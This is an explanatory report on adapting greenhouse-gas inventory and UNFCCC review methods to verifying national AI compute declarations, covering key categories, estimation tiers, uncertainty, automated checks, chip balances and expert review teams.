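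A key category is a source, or a carbon sink such as a forest, that has a large influence on the national total, its trend or its uncertainty. Goodwin, Paciornik and Gillenwater (2019) set out the tests in *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories*. In the level test, the agency divides each category's emissions by the sum for all categories, counting what forests absorb as a positive number. It then ranks the categories from largest to smallest and adds up their shares until they reach 95 per cent. The categories it has added are key.

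The trend test finds categories that are still small but changing fast. The agency calculates how much each category has changed since the base year, ignoring whether it rose or fell, and ranks the changes as before, again stopping at 95 per cent. The table applies both tests to the compute of an invented country, in H100-equivalents.

| Category | First declaration | Latest declaration | Share of latest total | Running total | Share of all changes |
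|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' own sites | 500,000 | 720,000 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 81.5% |
| Colocation sites | 150,000 | 170,000 | 17.0% | 89.0% | 7.4% |
| Government and military sites | 60,000 | 65,000 | 6.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Other companies' server rooms | 5,000 | 30,000 | 3.0% | 98.5% | 9.3% |
| Universities | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The level test selects the first three categories. The trend test adds the server rooms, which hold only 3 per cent of the compute but have grown sixfold. Universities are not a key category under either test, so a rough estimate would be enough for them.

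A second version of the analysis considers uncertainty as well as size. If the government and military figure is uncertain by 80 per cent, it could be wrong by 52,000 H100-equivalents. The cloud companies' figure is eleven times as large, but if it is uncertain by only 5 per cent, it could be wrong by 36,000. Better data on the government sites would then improve the total more than better data on the cloud companies, although the government sites are the ones a state would least like to open.

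The ranking depends on how the agency defines its categories. Goodwin and colleagues warn against splitting them too finely, because a large category divided into many small ones may no longer count as key. A state that wanted to avoid scrutiny could do this deliberately, so a compute treaty would have to fix the list of categories in advance.

The ranking is also unreliable if the inventory is incomplete, because it leaves out any source that nobody has estimated. Goodwin and colleagues therefore ask agencies to also use judgement, for example by checking a similar country's inventory or adding categories they expect to grow. For compute, the categories most likely to be missing are military sites and chips in storage.

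Even for a key category, the agency may use a simpler method if collecting the data for a better one would seriously reduce the resources for other key categories, provided that it documents why and gives the category priority for improvement. This is reasonable when the obstacle is money. In a compute treaty, the obstacle would often be that the state did not want to collect the data or let others see it, and a claim of limited resources would be hard to disprove.

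### A compute ladder

Nobody has agreed on tiers for compute. The ladder below is an illustration, and the country and its figures are invented.

| Tier | Data | Result in H100-equivalents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre power and default factors | 90,000 | The defaults may not fit the country |
| 2 | Chip deliveries by model and conversion factors | 176,000 | Chips leave or break after delivery |
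| 3 | Register of sites, checked by inspectors | 150,000 | Sites missing from the register |

The Tier 1 estimate starts with the 600 megawatts of electricity that the country's data centres have under contract. The agency assumes that they draw 80 per cent of this, or 480 megawatts. It divides by 1.6 to remove cooling and other overheads, which leaves 300 megawatts for the computers. The 1.6 is the average ratio of total power to computing power in EU data centres in 2023, according to Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*. If 40 per cent of the computers' power goes to AI, and each kilowatt supports 0.75 H100-equivalents, the total is 90,000 H100-equivalents.

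The AI share is the least certain input. At 20 per cent the estimate would be 45,000, and at 60 per cent it would be 135,000. The factor of 0.75 is about right for a server full of H100s, but newer chips deliver more computing per kilowatt. The default would therefore understate the compute of countries with the most modern hardware, where accuracy would matter most for a treaty. Similarly, the Tier 1 factors in the first electronics chapter mostly reflected chips of the late 1990s, and Bartos and colleagues noted that countries making more advanced products without emission controls would need higher factors. An estimate based on power drawn also leaves out chips that are switched off or still in boxes.

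**Tier 2.** Customs and sales records show deliveries of 60,000 H100s, 50,000 older A100s and 40,000 chips of a newer model. With conversion factors of 1, 0.32 and 2.5, the total is 60,000 + 16,000 + 100,000 = 176,000 H100-equivalents. Chips are expensive, so buyers and sellers have good reason to record them accurately. But some delivered chips may since have failed, been scrapped or gone abroad. The records also omit smuggled chips, and a country that makes its own chips would need factory records as well.

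Under Tier 3, each site lists its chips by model and serial number, and inspectors check the list, which they can do without counting every chip. The IPCC's guidance on sampling describes surveying 1,500 farms by dividing them into 15 types, visiting 10 of the 100 farms of each type and multiplying the results by 10. Inspectors could likewise group the racks by chip model and open one in ten of each group, as long as they chose the racks at random after they arrived.

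They find 57,000 H100s, 25,000 A100s and 34,000 of the newer chips, or 150,000 H100-equivalents in total. The owners can show that they scrapped 3,000 H100s and sold 25,000 A100s abroad. Nobody can account for another 6,000 of the newer chips, worth 15,000 H100-equivalents. These may have left the country without paperwork, or they may be in an unregistered building. Tier 3 gives the best figure for the registered sites, but only the cruder Tier 2 records show that chips may be missing.

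In this example, a state would choose Tier 1 if it wanted to appear small and Tier 2 if it wanted more votes. A treaty should therefore set the tier by the size of the site. Large sites would need Tier 3, medium ones could use delivery records, and only clusters too small to list could use power-based estimates. The treaty text drafted at MIRI is stricter, since it requires something like Tier 3 for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

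Two rules from the electronics chapter would be worth copying. The first puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a reduction. Under the 2019 rules, a factory gets no credit for control equipment unless the equipment is suitable for the gas and the factory runs and maintains it to the manufacturer's specifications. Rules for compute declarations could likewise require a state to prove that chips were broken or exported before subtracting them from its total.

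The second is a test for models. A factory that cannot meter the gas going to each process may estimate it with a model, but it must compare the estimates with actual consumption over at least 30 days. If the two differ by more than 20 per cent, it must revise the model. States could test power-based estimates in the same way, at sites where inspectors have already counted the chips.

### Combining the uncertainties

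A total of 150,000 means little without some idea of how wrong it could be. Inventory agencies state a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range they are 95 per cent confident contains the true value, usually as a percentage above and below the estimate. UNFCCC's *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025), prepared for a webinar, presents two ways to calculate the interval: error propagation, which needs only a spreadsheet, and Monte Carlo simulation.

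Error propagation uses two formulas, which the IPCC's *Uncertainties* (2019) sets out. When an agency multiplies quantities, such as activity data and an emission factor, the uncertainty of the product is

U = √(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the percentage uncertainties of the quantities. When it adds quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, the uncertainty of the sum is

U = √((U₁x₁)² + (U₂x₂)² + … + (Uₙxₙ)²) ÷ |x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ|

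The agency uses the first formula for each source and the second to combine the sources into a national total.

At a time when inspectors have visited only the largest of the invented country's three sites, the agency has estimated the second from delivery records and the third from its power supply. The delivery records give the number of chips at the second site to within 18 per cent, but they do not always name the model, so the average conversion factor is uncertain by 24 per cent. The first formula gives a combined uncertainty of √(18² + 24²), or 30 per cent.

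| Site | Method | Estimate | Uncertainty | Uncertainty in H100-equivalents | Squared, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inspection | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 100 |
| B | Delivery records | 40,000 | 30% | 12,000 | 144 |
| C | Power supply | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 64 |
| Total | | 150,000 | 11.7% | 17,550 | 308 |

The squares add up to 308 million. The square root of that sum is about 17,550, or 11.7 per cent of 150,000. The state would therefore declare a total between about 132,000 and 168,000. The total is much more certain than two of its three parts because independent errors partly cancel when one estimate is too high and another is too low.

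The calculation also shows which site to inspect next. Site B contributes most to the uncertainty, although it is less than half the size of Site A. Reducing Site B's uncertainty from 30 to 10 per cent would lower the total's uncertainty to 8.9 per cent, while halving Site A's would lower it only to 10.2 per cent.

The formulas can be unreliable even when everyone reports honestly. Error propagation works best when the individual uncertainties are small, and the IPCC considers the formula for products reasonably accurate when they are below about 30 per cent. Site C's uncertainty is 80 per cent, which is too large for this method to be reliable. The alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each quantity from its likely range, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The range that contains 95 per cent of the results is the confidence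 interval. This method can handle large and lopsided uncertainties, but someone still has to supply the likely ranges.

Correlated errors can make the total more uncertain. Suppose the agency relied on one supplier's delivery data for all three sites, and the supplier overstated every delivery. The errors would no longer cancel, and in the worst case they would add up to 10,000 + 12,000 + 8,000 = 30,000, or 20 per cent of the total instead of 11.7 per cent.

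The formula becomes more misleading as the number of sites grows. If a country has 100 sites of 1,500 H100-equivalents, each uncertain by 30 per cent, the formula for sums gives an uncertainty of only 3 per cent for the total. But if all 100 estimates use the same faulty figure for computing per kilowatt, the true uncertainty is still 30 per cent. The IPCC advises including the correlation in the calculation or combining the related sources before applying the formula. In this case, the agency would treat the 100 sites as one.

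The formula combines only the uncertainties of sites that someone has estimated, so it leaves out hidden sites. If the country had a fourth, hidden site with 50,000 H100-equivalents, its true total would be 200,000, far above the upper limit of 168,000, but the declaration would still give an uncertainty of 11.7 per cent. Better inspection of the known sites would make this worse by narrowing the range around the wrong total.

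The IPCC says data from a complete count are often "precise but inaccurate". The random errors are small, but the count may miss the same group every time, for example because nonrespondents differ from respondents. This error tends to stay about the same from year to year, so the trend can look smooth and believable. Companies and ministries that ignore a compute survey would probably also differ from those that answer it.

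Comparing the estimate with other data can put limits on such an error. The IPCC suggests treating every value between the limits as equally likely if there is no reason to prefer one. In the invented country, the missing chips could add between zero and 15,000 H100-equivalents after full inspection. The declaration should report that range on a separate line instead of merging it with the sampling error. Inspecting more known sites could reduce the sampling error, but only a search for the missing chips could show how much they add.

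### What governments already collect

A compute declaration would be easier to introduce if governments already had some of the data. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had sufficient data on its national AI compute. The OECD drew on an expert group led by people from Nvidia, the AI company Anthropic and the British government, who were among those best placed to know. China publishes a national total, but other states could not check it because its definitions have gaps.

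The European Union has the most relevant reporting system, although its purpose is to save energy. Every data centre whose computers have a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts must report its energy and water consumption, waste heat and renewable energy use each year. The reports go into an EU database, either directly or through a national scheme, and the European Commission publishes aggregate figures. Ebert, Alder and colleagues explain that the operator normally measures the computers' energy use at the uninterruptible power supply, the equipment that keeps them running during a power cut.

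These reports would supply better Tier 1 data than electricity contracts because they separate the computers' consumption from that of the cooling. The main uncertainty would remain because, as Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, rules for facilities do not distinguish AI from other computing. A data centre running websites could report the same consumption as one running AI models.

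The 500-kilowatt threshold is also high for this purpose. At the ladder's default of 0.75 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, it corresponds to 375 H100-equivalents, more than twenty times the MIRI limit of 16. Germany's reporting threshold is 300 kilowatts, or about 225 H100-equivalents.

The obvious next step would be to add a question about the number of accelerators of each model, but colocation operators often could not answer it. The expert study behind the EU scheme rejected metering at the computers because colocation operators have no direct access to their customers' machines. The question would have to go to the customers, and German law offers a way to reach them. It requires operators to tell customers their energy use each year, and requires customers whose equipment exceeds 50 kilowatts to set up an energy management system.

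The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document the computing and energy used for training, and to notify the Commission if training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to estimate the number of operations in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service. The first uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and the second uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. They suggest comparing the two results as one way to verify a developer's figure.

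This would help to check reports of large training runs, but it is a poor guide to a country's capacity. A developer can train a model in one country and register it in another. The final training run may also account for only a small part of a company's computing. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 5.7 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024, while research and development used 64.5 per cent. A declaration based on the training of finished models would have missed most of the company's other computing.

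The United States, which has more of this hardware than any other country, collects less information about it. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues write that the federal government is cutting back environmental oversight to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, and that the securities regulator no longer enforces federal rules on climate disclosure. Several states have acted on data centres' energy use. California has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026, but its law does not cover computing or energy. Very few of the eleven jurisdictions in the survey require data centres or AI developers to disclose their energy use.

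For a first declaration, many governments would therefore depend on private data, as inventory agencies do when chipmakers keep their production secret. Beu and colleagues list several commercial databases that give the location and capacity of individual chip plants. Epoch AI's estimates for data centres could serve the same purpose and would suit a Tier 1 estimate. But governments using the same database would share its errors, and these would not cancel out when their declarations were added up.

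## Checking the figures before experts are sent

Software can do much of the work of checking a state's filed figures for mistakes before any foreign expert reads the report. In 2025 the climate secretariat put a whole year's inventories through such a check, called the simplified review, for the first time.

### The simplified review of 2025

Inventories were due on 15 April. The secretariat then had six weeks to send each state a draft of its findings, the state had four weeks to comment, and the secretariat had four more weeks to address the comments and publish. The software meant for the job was not ready. In *Report back on requests from the first BTR LRs meeting*, a presentation for the secretariat, Torres (2025) explains that staff built a substitute in Excel in three months without extra money. Staff checked each draft before sending it.

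The process could be very quick. Türkiye filed late, on 2 June, and received its draft the next day. UNFCCC reports that all the drafts went out within six weeks, but its timetable shows that the United Kingdom, which filed on 15 April, waited just over eight weeks, until 11 June. France took nine weeks to comment instead of four. Even so, the whole cycle took less than four months.

The Excel tool ran seven tests, which produced 7,712 findings.

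| Test | What triggers a finding | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation keys | A key has changed since the previous inventory | 3,250 | 42.1% |
| Time series | A yearly change in emissions has a z-score above 3 | 1,628 | 21.1% |
| Completeness | The state uses the key NE (not estimated), or a gas or sector is missing from the summary table | 1,210 | 15.7% |
| Recalculations | The state has revised an earlier figure by more than 2% | 724 | 9.4% |
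| Implied emission factors | A factor is outside the range for developed countries | 402 | 5.2% |
| Key categories | A category has become key since the previous inventory | 385 | 5.0% |
| Reference approach | Two ways of calculating fuel use or its emissions differ by more than 5% | 113 | 1.5% |

A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. The secretariat calculated z-scores for the yearly changes in each category and gas over the full series of years. An implied emission factor is a state's reported emissions divided by its activity data, and the permitted range was the median for developed countries plus or minus two standard deviations. The tests for recalculations and notation keys covered only the reference year of the state's climate target (1990 for Spain) and the latest year that both inventories included. The recalculation test also excluded categories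 that the Paris rules define as insignificant.

The secretariat had also planned to check whether states used the more demanding methods where the rules call for them. It dropped this check because the data tables were not detailed enough. Designers of a compute declaration could avoid this problem by including a column for the method used at each site.

### A finding is a flag, not an error

The tests produced an average of 188 findings per state. UNFCCC's *Report on the simplified review of the national inventory report of Spain* (2025) warns that the findings come from automated checks and "do not necessarily indicate issues". For example, the tool flagged falls in Spain's carbon dioxide emissions between 2019 and 2020 of 17.8 per cent for road transport and 51.6 per cent for domestic aviation. The falls were unusually large because the pandemic had kept people at home.

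One gap can also produce many findings. Spain did not estimate emissions from multilateral operations, a small category outside the national total. The tool recorded this as eight findings, one for each of three gases and one for their total, in each of two years.

Blank cells inflated the count far more. Torres (2026), in *Report back on requests from the second BTR LRs meeting*, shows that three states had left cells empty where they had previously entered NO (not occurring). These blanks produced 1,544 findings, a fifth of the total for all 41 states. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of how good an inventory is. Ranking states by it would put these three near the bottom, even though the blanks may have come from trouble with new reporting software.

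Twenty-nine states commented on individual findings. The secretariat passes these comments to the next expert team but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 7,712 findings were real mistakes. Of the 33 states that answered a survey, 94 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied and none was dissatisfied. They found the tests of time series and emission factors most useful. But states had little reason to object to a review that burdened them so little, and their satisfaction doesn't show that it caught errors.

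Three states objected to findings about recalculations that they had already explained in their written reports. Several wanted to know the range that their emission factors had fallen outside. Others thought testing every year back to the start of the series was excessive.

The lead reviewers, who head the expert review teams, considered these complaints in Bonn in May 2026. According to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), they judged the procedures "robust and fit for purpose" but asked for changes before the next simplified review, in 2027. They asked the secretariat to test only the most recent five years of each time series (it had proposed three) and to publish the ranges for emission factors. They also asked it to take its information on missing estimates from the table where states explain them, and to improve how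 it identifies changed notation keys and new key categories.

### Reading the written reports with AI

The Excel tool could not read the written part of a state's report. The secretariat tried AI on the written parts in 2025. According to Torres, the AI gave incorrect answers to specific questions, and a person would have had to check every answer. The secretariat therefore left AI out of that year's review. Torres does not name the model or say what share of its answers were wrong.

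In his 2026 presentation, Torres again reported that AI alone had not been accurate and that confirming its findings would take a lot of staff time. The lead reviewers nevertheless asked the secretariat to test a few AI tools, if it can find the money. Models have improved greatly since the 2025 trial, so that trial is now weak evidence of what they can do.

The trial also set a high standard. The secretariat cannot afford to have experts read the documents during a simplified review, and Torres expects this still to be the case in 2027. Without AI, nobody reads them until the next full review. An imperfect model could still be useful if it quoted the passage behind each answer, because staff could check a quotation in a minute. It might also have prevented the complaints about recalculations, since the explanations were already in the text.

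### Calculating the same total twice

Six of the seven tests look for oddities within a state's tables or compare them with other inventories. The comparison between the reference and sectoral approaches brings in data of another kind. The sectoral approach adds up the fuel burned in power stations, factories, vehicles and homes. The reference approach ignores who burned the fuel and starts from the national supply. Treanton, Ibitoye and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Approach*, a chapter of the IPCC Guidelines, define apparent consumption as

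apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − fuel for international transport − increase in stocks

The agency converts the result into energy and then into carbon. It subtracts carbon not burned as fuel, such as the carbon in bitumen for roads, and multiplies the rest by 44/12, the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule relative to its carbon atom.

Suppose a country mines 10 million tonnes of coal, imports 5 million, exports 2 million and adds 1 million to its stockpiles. Its apparent consumption is 12 million tonnes. If its power stations, factories and homes report burning 11.2 million, the supply figure is about 7 per cent higher, and the secretariat would flag the difference.

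Treanton and colleagues write that the gap is typically 5 per cent or less. An older version of the reporting tables asked states to explain any gap in carbon dioxide above 2 per cent, according to training material from the GHG Institute. The supply figure should usually be slightly higher, because some fuel leaks or evaporates before anyone can burn it. Larger gaps can arise when consumers build up stocks, when refineries' inputs and outputs don't match, or when some fuel use goes unrecorded.

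Spain's inventory had a 28 per cent gap in the energy from coal and other solid fuels. The tool did not flag the carbon dioxide from the same fuels, so a difference in definitions seems more likely than missing coal.

Treanton and colleagues advise agencies to investigate even small gaps between supply and demand if supply is higher year after year. Random errors should produce gaps in both directions, so a gap of 3 per cent in the same direction for ten years is more suspicious than a single gap of 7 per cent.

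### A balance for chips

The same method would work for compute, except that chips accumulate, so the calculation has to start with the stock at the beginning of the year:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

A hypothetical country that makes no chips starts the year with 120,000 H100-equivalents, imports 60,000, exports 5,000 and retires 10,000. It should end the year with 165,000, but the sites in its declaration add up to 150,000. The difference of 15,000 is 10 per cent of the declared total, twice the threshold for fuel.

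Reviewers should ask the state about the gap before drawing conclusions, because it could have many innocent explanations:

- Chips cleared customs just before the count and had not reached a data centre.
- Operators were waiting for buildings or electricity and forgot to list the chips they had in storage.
- Chips left the country inside complete servers, which customs officers recorded as ordinary computers.
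- Owners scrapped broken chips without reporting it.
- Small companies and universities bought chips for clusters below the reporting threshold.
- Customs records listed 10,000 H100s as a newer model worth 2.5 H100-equivalents each, which would account for the whole gap.
- Officials counted chips once on arrival and again when a local factory built them into servers.

Inventory agencies avoid the last mistake, double counting, by leaving out petrol production, since they have already counted its carbon in the crude oil. Each explanation would also leave different records, such as warehouse receipts, repair logs or export papers, and reviewers could ask for the ones that would support the state's answer.

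Uncertain data could also explain part of the gap. Suppose the opening stock is uncertain by 5 per cent, imports by 10, exports by 20, retirements by 30 and the declared total by 3. If the errors are independent, the formula for sums gives the gap an uncertainty of about 10,100 H100-equivalents. A gap of 15,000 is then unlikely to be due to chance. But if imports are uncertain by 20 per cent, the uncertainty rises to 14,500, almost as large as the gap. Most flags from a 5 per cent threshold would then be caused by bad customs data. Treanton and colleagues put the uncertainty of fuel data at about 5 per cent for countries with well-developed statistics and 10 per cent for others. Few customs services have experience recording AI accelerators by model, so errors could be larger at first.

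The balance would also show when sites declared more than the expected stock. If they declared 180,000 H100-equivalents and the expected stock was 165,000, chips might have entered the country without passing through customs, or two operators might have listed the same chips.

Reviewers should open the next year's balance with 165,000 chips, rather than the declared 150,000, until the state accounts for the difference. Otherwise the missing 15,000 would disappear from the accounts unexplained. Reviewers would also need a limit set as a number of chips, as well as a percentage, because once the declared stock had grown to 300,000, the same missing chips would amount to only 5 per cent and would no longer trigger a flag.

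### Tests that would fail at first

The tests for recalculations, changed notation keys and new key categories produced 57 per cent of the climate findings in 2025. They compare an inventory with the previous one, so they would not work on a first compute declaration. The completeness test would work immediately, and so would the chip balance if states had trade records.

The z-score test would take much longer to become useful, for a mathematical reason. A single extreme value raises the standard deviation against which the test measures it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, give the largest z-score that any value can reach among n values:

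largest possible z-score = (n − 1) ÷ √n

To see why, suppose that all but one of n values equal x and the last is x + ny. The average is x + y, so the last value is (n − 1)y above it. The standard deviation is y√n. The last value is therefore (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the average, however large the jump is.

The largest possible z-score is 2.85 with ten values and 3.02 with eleven. A threshold of 3 therefore cannot flag anything until a state has reported eleven yearly changes, which takes twelve annual declarations. If a state added 20,000 H100-equivalents a year for nine years and then 5 million in the tenth, the z-score for the tenth year would be 2.85. The test works for Spain's emissions series, which has 33 yearly changes.

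The limit also affects the change the lead reviewers requested for 2027. Testing only the last five years makes sense if the secretariat still calculates the average and standard deviation from the whole series. If it used only five yearly changes, the highest possible score would be 1.79 and the test would never flag anything.

Data from before the treaty would not help much. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts its count of Nvidia's chips in 2022 because sales since then should cover a very large majority of those still in use. More frequent reporting would help more, since the 90-day updates in the MIRI draft would provide eleven changes between updates in less than three years.

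Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a modified z-score, which uses medians because a few extreme values hardly affect them:

modified z-score = 0.6745 × (value − median) ÷ median distance from the median

One suggested rule flags any annual change whose modified z-score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. Suppose a state's stock grows by 18, 20, 21, 19, 22, 20, 23, 19, 21 and finally 60 thousand H100-equivalents in successive years. The last change has an ordinary z-score of 2.83, which is too low to flag, but a modified z-score of 17.8.

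The modified score has its own weakness when growth is fast. If a state's compute doubled every year for ten years, the last two increases would score about 7 and 15 even though nothing unusual had happened. Reviewers should therefore test percentage growth instead of the number of chips added. They should also expect chance alone to produce some false alarms when they test hundreds of sites. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that the largest of just 40 random values from a normal distribution has a 5 per cent chance of being at least three standard deviations above the average.

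Comparing countries would be harder still. The climate secretariat can compare Spain's emission factors with those of dozens of other developed countries, but a compute treaty might start with the United States, China and two or three others, whose hardware differs because of export controls. With four countries or fewer, a test that flags values more than two sample standard deviations from the median would never flag anything.

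Reviewers could compare data centres instead of countries. They could calculate the H100-equivalents per kilowatt at every declared site that uses a particular chip and look for sites far from the median. Even with only three treaty members, there could be hundreds of sites to compare.

### Evidence from outside the declaration

The chip balance is only as reliable as the data on imports, exports and retirements, which come from the same government that makes the declaration. Emissions reviewers have a similar problem. Treanton and colleagues name the International Energy Agency and the United Nations as the main sources of international energy statistics, but both rely on data that countries supply. Evidence on compute could be more independent, because much of it comes from companies in other countries.

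**Chip makers' sales.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. For Nvidia, Epoch divides revenue by estimated prices. The table compares some of its estimates with figures the companies later gave or Epoch used as a check.

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
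|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2, to end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

The Nvidia figures exclude China. Epoch AI took Nvidia's own total into account when it set its Hopper prices, so the close match is not an independent test. The Amazon estimate is Epoch's original one from January 2026, and Epoch has since adopted Amazon's figure. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in its Amazon estimates.

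The estimates for Huawei, whose chips would matter a lot in a treaty with China, are further apart. For 2025, Epoch cites figures of about 805,000 chips from the research firm SemiAnalysis, 700,000 from the broker Bernstein and 200,000 from the US Commerce Department. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

Sales figures would be best for checking the world total. If every state filed a declaration, reviewers could add them up and compare the total with the number of chips sold minus the number retired. A shortfall would show that some chips were missing from the declarations, and an excess would suggest that two states had counted the same ones. Reviewers would have to allow for delays, since a chip may leave the factory months before anyone switches it on. The number retired would also be uncertain, because Epoch estimates a chip's typical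 life at three to six years.

Public sales data are much less useful for checking a single country. Epoch AI also estimates which companies own the world's chips, but an owner's nationality does not show where its chips are. Most leading AI developers also use chips they do not own. A treaty could give reviewers better records. Scher and colleagues propose that governments obtain several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, and that international inspectors be able to check samples of them. If the records gave the customer and delivery address for each shipment, reviewers could calculate a country's imports without relying on its customs service.

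**Power supply.** The world's AI chips take more than 10 gigawatts to run, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, or roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At this rate the invented country's declared chips would need about 100 megawatts and the missing ones about 10 megawatts. The Tier 1 default for a server full of H100s implies about twice as much power per chip, so electricity figures can reveal an error of a factor of two or three in a declaration, but not an error of 10 per cent.

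Electricity figures are more useful for checking a single building than a whole country. A load of 10 megawatts is small in national statistics, but a grid operator would know about any customer that size. Scher and colleagues suggest that unusually high consumption at a site could prompt an inspection.

Satellite images can show large data centres and the power lines that supply them. Scher and colleagues add that thermal images can generally identify data centres by the heat they give off. However, Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

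Epoch AI combines images with company statements to estimate how many chips a site holds. Its 80 per cent confidence interval generally extends by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and even if the intervals are right, the true count should fall outside them at one site in five. Its end-of-2025 estimate for an Amazon site at Madison, Mississippi, was about 320,000 Trainium2 chips, with a range of 213,000 to 480,000. A range that wide could not confirm or rule out a gap of 15,000 in a national total of 150,000.

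Images could still show whether a state had left a large building off its list, because this doesn't require estimating the number of chips. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. Reviewers could likewise use them to supplement the chip balance. If the balance was 15,000 chips short and recent images showed an unlisted building with new power lines and cooling equipment, reviewers would know which site to ask about first.

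## Sending in the expert review team

Software can show that a country's coal supply is larger than its reported use, but somebody still has to ask why. In climate reporting, this is the job of the expert review team, a small group of specialists from other countries who question the national agency and publish their findings.

### Who the reviewers are

The review rules that the Conference of the Parties adopted in 2014 (decision 13/CP.20) also govern who may serve on a team. Governments, and sometimes intergovernmental organisations, nominate experts to a roster, and the secretariat picks a team from it for each review. According to the UNFCCC, members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent the governments that nominated them. Nobody may review their own country, or one that nominated them or pays their costs. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I Party and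 one from outside that group. Where possible, at least one member is fluent in the country's language. A team with exactly the same members may not review a country twice in a row.

The Paris Agreement keeps most of these rules and requires every reviewer to train. UNFCCC's *Training programme for technical experts participating in the technical expert review* describes free online courses followed by exams, which candidates can take only after their government confirms their nomination. The secretariat had certified 1,700 experts by June 2025, according to Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025).

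A long roster does not guarantee enough reviewers. Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process*, counted 1,147 inventory experts on the roster in late 2017, but only 519 had passed the exams. Only 503 people took part in inventory reviews between 2000 and 2018. Over a recent three-year period, 73 countries supplied no reviewers, while Brazil, China and Japan each supplied at least 30. Industrialised countries pay for their own experts, and many good reviewers stop reviewing when they leave government because nobody pays for their travel any more.

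For compute, the pool would be smaller still, and the nationality rule would not remove the most important conflicts of interest. Most people who can interpret the records of a large AI cluster learned to do so at a chip designer, a cloud company or an AI developer. The invented data centre in Malaysia, for example, has chips owned by an American company and a Chinese tenant. A British engineer employed by the American company could join the team reviewing Malaysia and would then be checking their employer's chips, because the climate rules cover only ties to the Malaysian state. A Canadian from a competing cloud company could also join, and would learn a rival's capacity.

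A compute treaty would therefore need to exclude anyone who had recently worked for, held shares in or sold services to a company that owns, rents or supplies the chips under review. A strict version of this rule might exclude almost everyone with the necessary skills. The treaty body could avoid this by employing reviewers permanently and requiring them to give up outside interests. Hanle and colleagues also suggested a standing group of experts for climate review, though mainly to save time. The group would examine each report first, and a smaller visiting team would then follow up its findings.

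The pairing of lead reviewers would be worth adapting. Climate negotiators divided the world into industrialised and developing countries, but in an AI treaty the more important division would probably be between the United States and China, along with their partners. A report signed by a lead reviewer from each side would be harder to dismiss as biased, though it might take longer to agree on because the whole team is responsible for the text.

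### One review from start to finish

Under the Paris Agreement, the team reviews a country's biennial transparency report, which includes the inventory and the country's progress towards its climate target. The UNFCCC lists every such review up to 19 May 2026. Germany's took place from 8 to 12 September 2025 in Dessau, where the Federal Environment Agency has its headquarters. The table shows the deadlines for that review, based on the Paris timetable set out by Hanle and colleagues. The actual steps may have happened earlier or later.

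| Step | Time allowed | Deadline for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat and country agree on the week | 14 weeks before it | 2 June 2025 |
| Secretariat forms the team | 10 weeks before | 30 June |
| Team sends its first questions | 4 weeks before | 11 August |
| Country answers | 2 weeks before | 25 August |
| Review week, ending with the team's preliminary findings | 5 days | 8–12 September |
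| Team sends its draft report | 2 months after | 12 November |
| Country comments on the draft | 1 month | 12 December |
| Team completes the final report | 1 month | 12 January 2026 |

The advance questions save time during the review week. If the country can explain a sudden fall in cement emissions by naming a plant that closed, the team can move on. Commenting on the draft lets the country correct misunderstandings before anyone else reads them.

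The whole process takes 32 weeks if everyone is on time, and they often are not. By the end of May 2025, teams had completed 32 review weeks. Four months later, all the resulting reports should have been finished under the timetable, but the secretariat had published 11, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). The rules allow up to twelve months from the start of a review, so the other reports did not necessarily breach them, but a country waiting for its report has less time to act on it before the next one is due.

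Hanle and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the reviewers' other jobs. The reviewers are unpaid, and some "disappear" after the review week, leaving the rest of the team to finish the report. Hanle and colleagues recommended paying experts when they complete the work. The Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for emission-cutting projects in developing countries, paid the experts who assessed projects and methods this way.

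Reviewers also raise too many minor points. Hanle and colleagues write that experts often feel obliged to record every problem, however small. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Report* (2025), published by PATPA, an international partnership on climate reporting, records suggestions from a 2025 meeting of people who prepare national reports. Participants complained about the number of questions and asked for guidance on what is "good enough". Many of them had a stake in easier reviews, but experienced reviewers like Hanle and colleagues make the same criticism.

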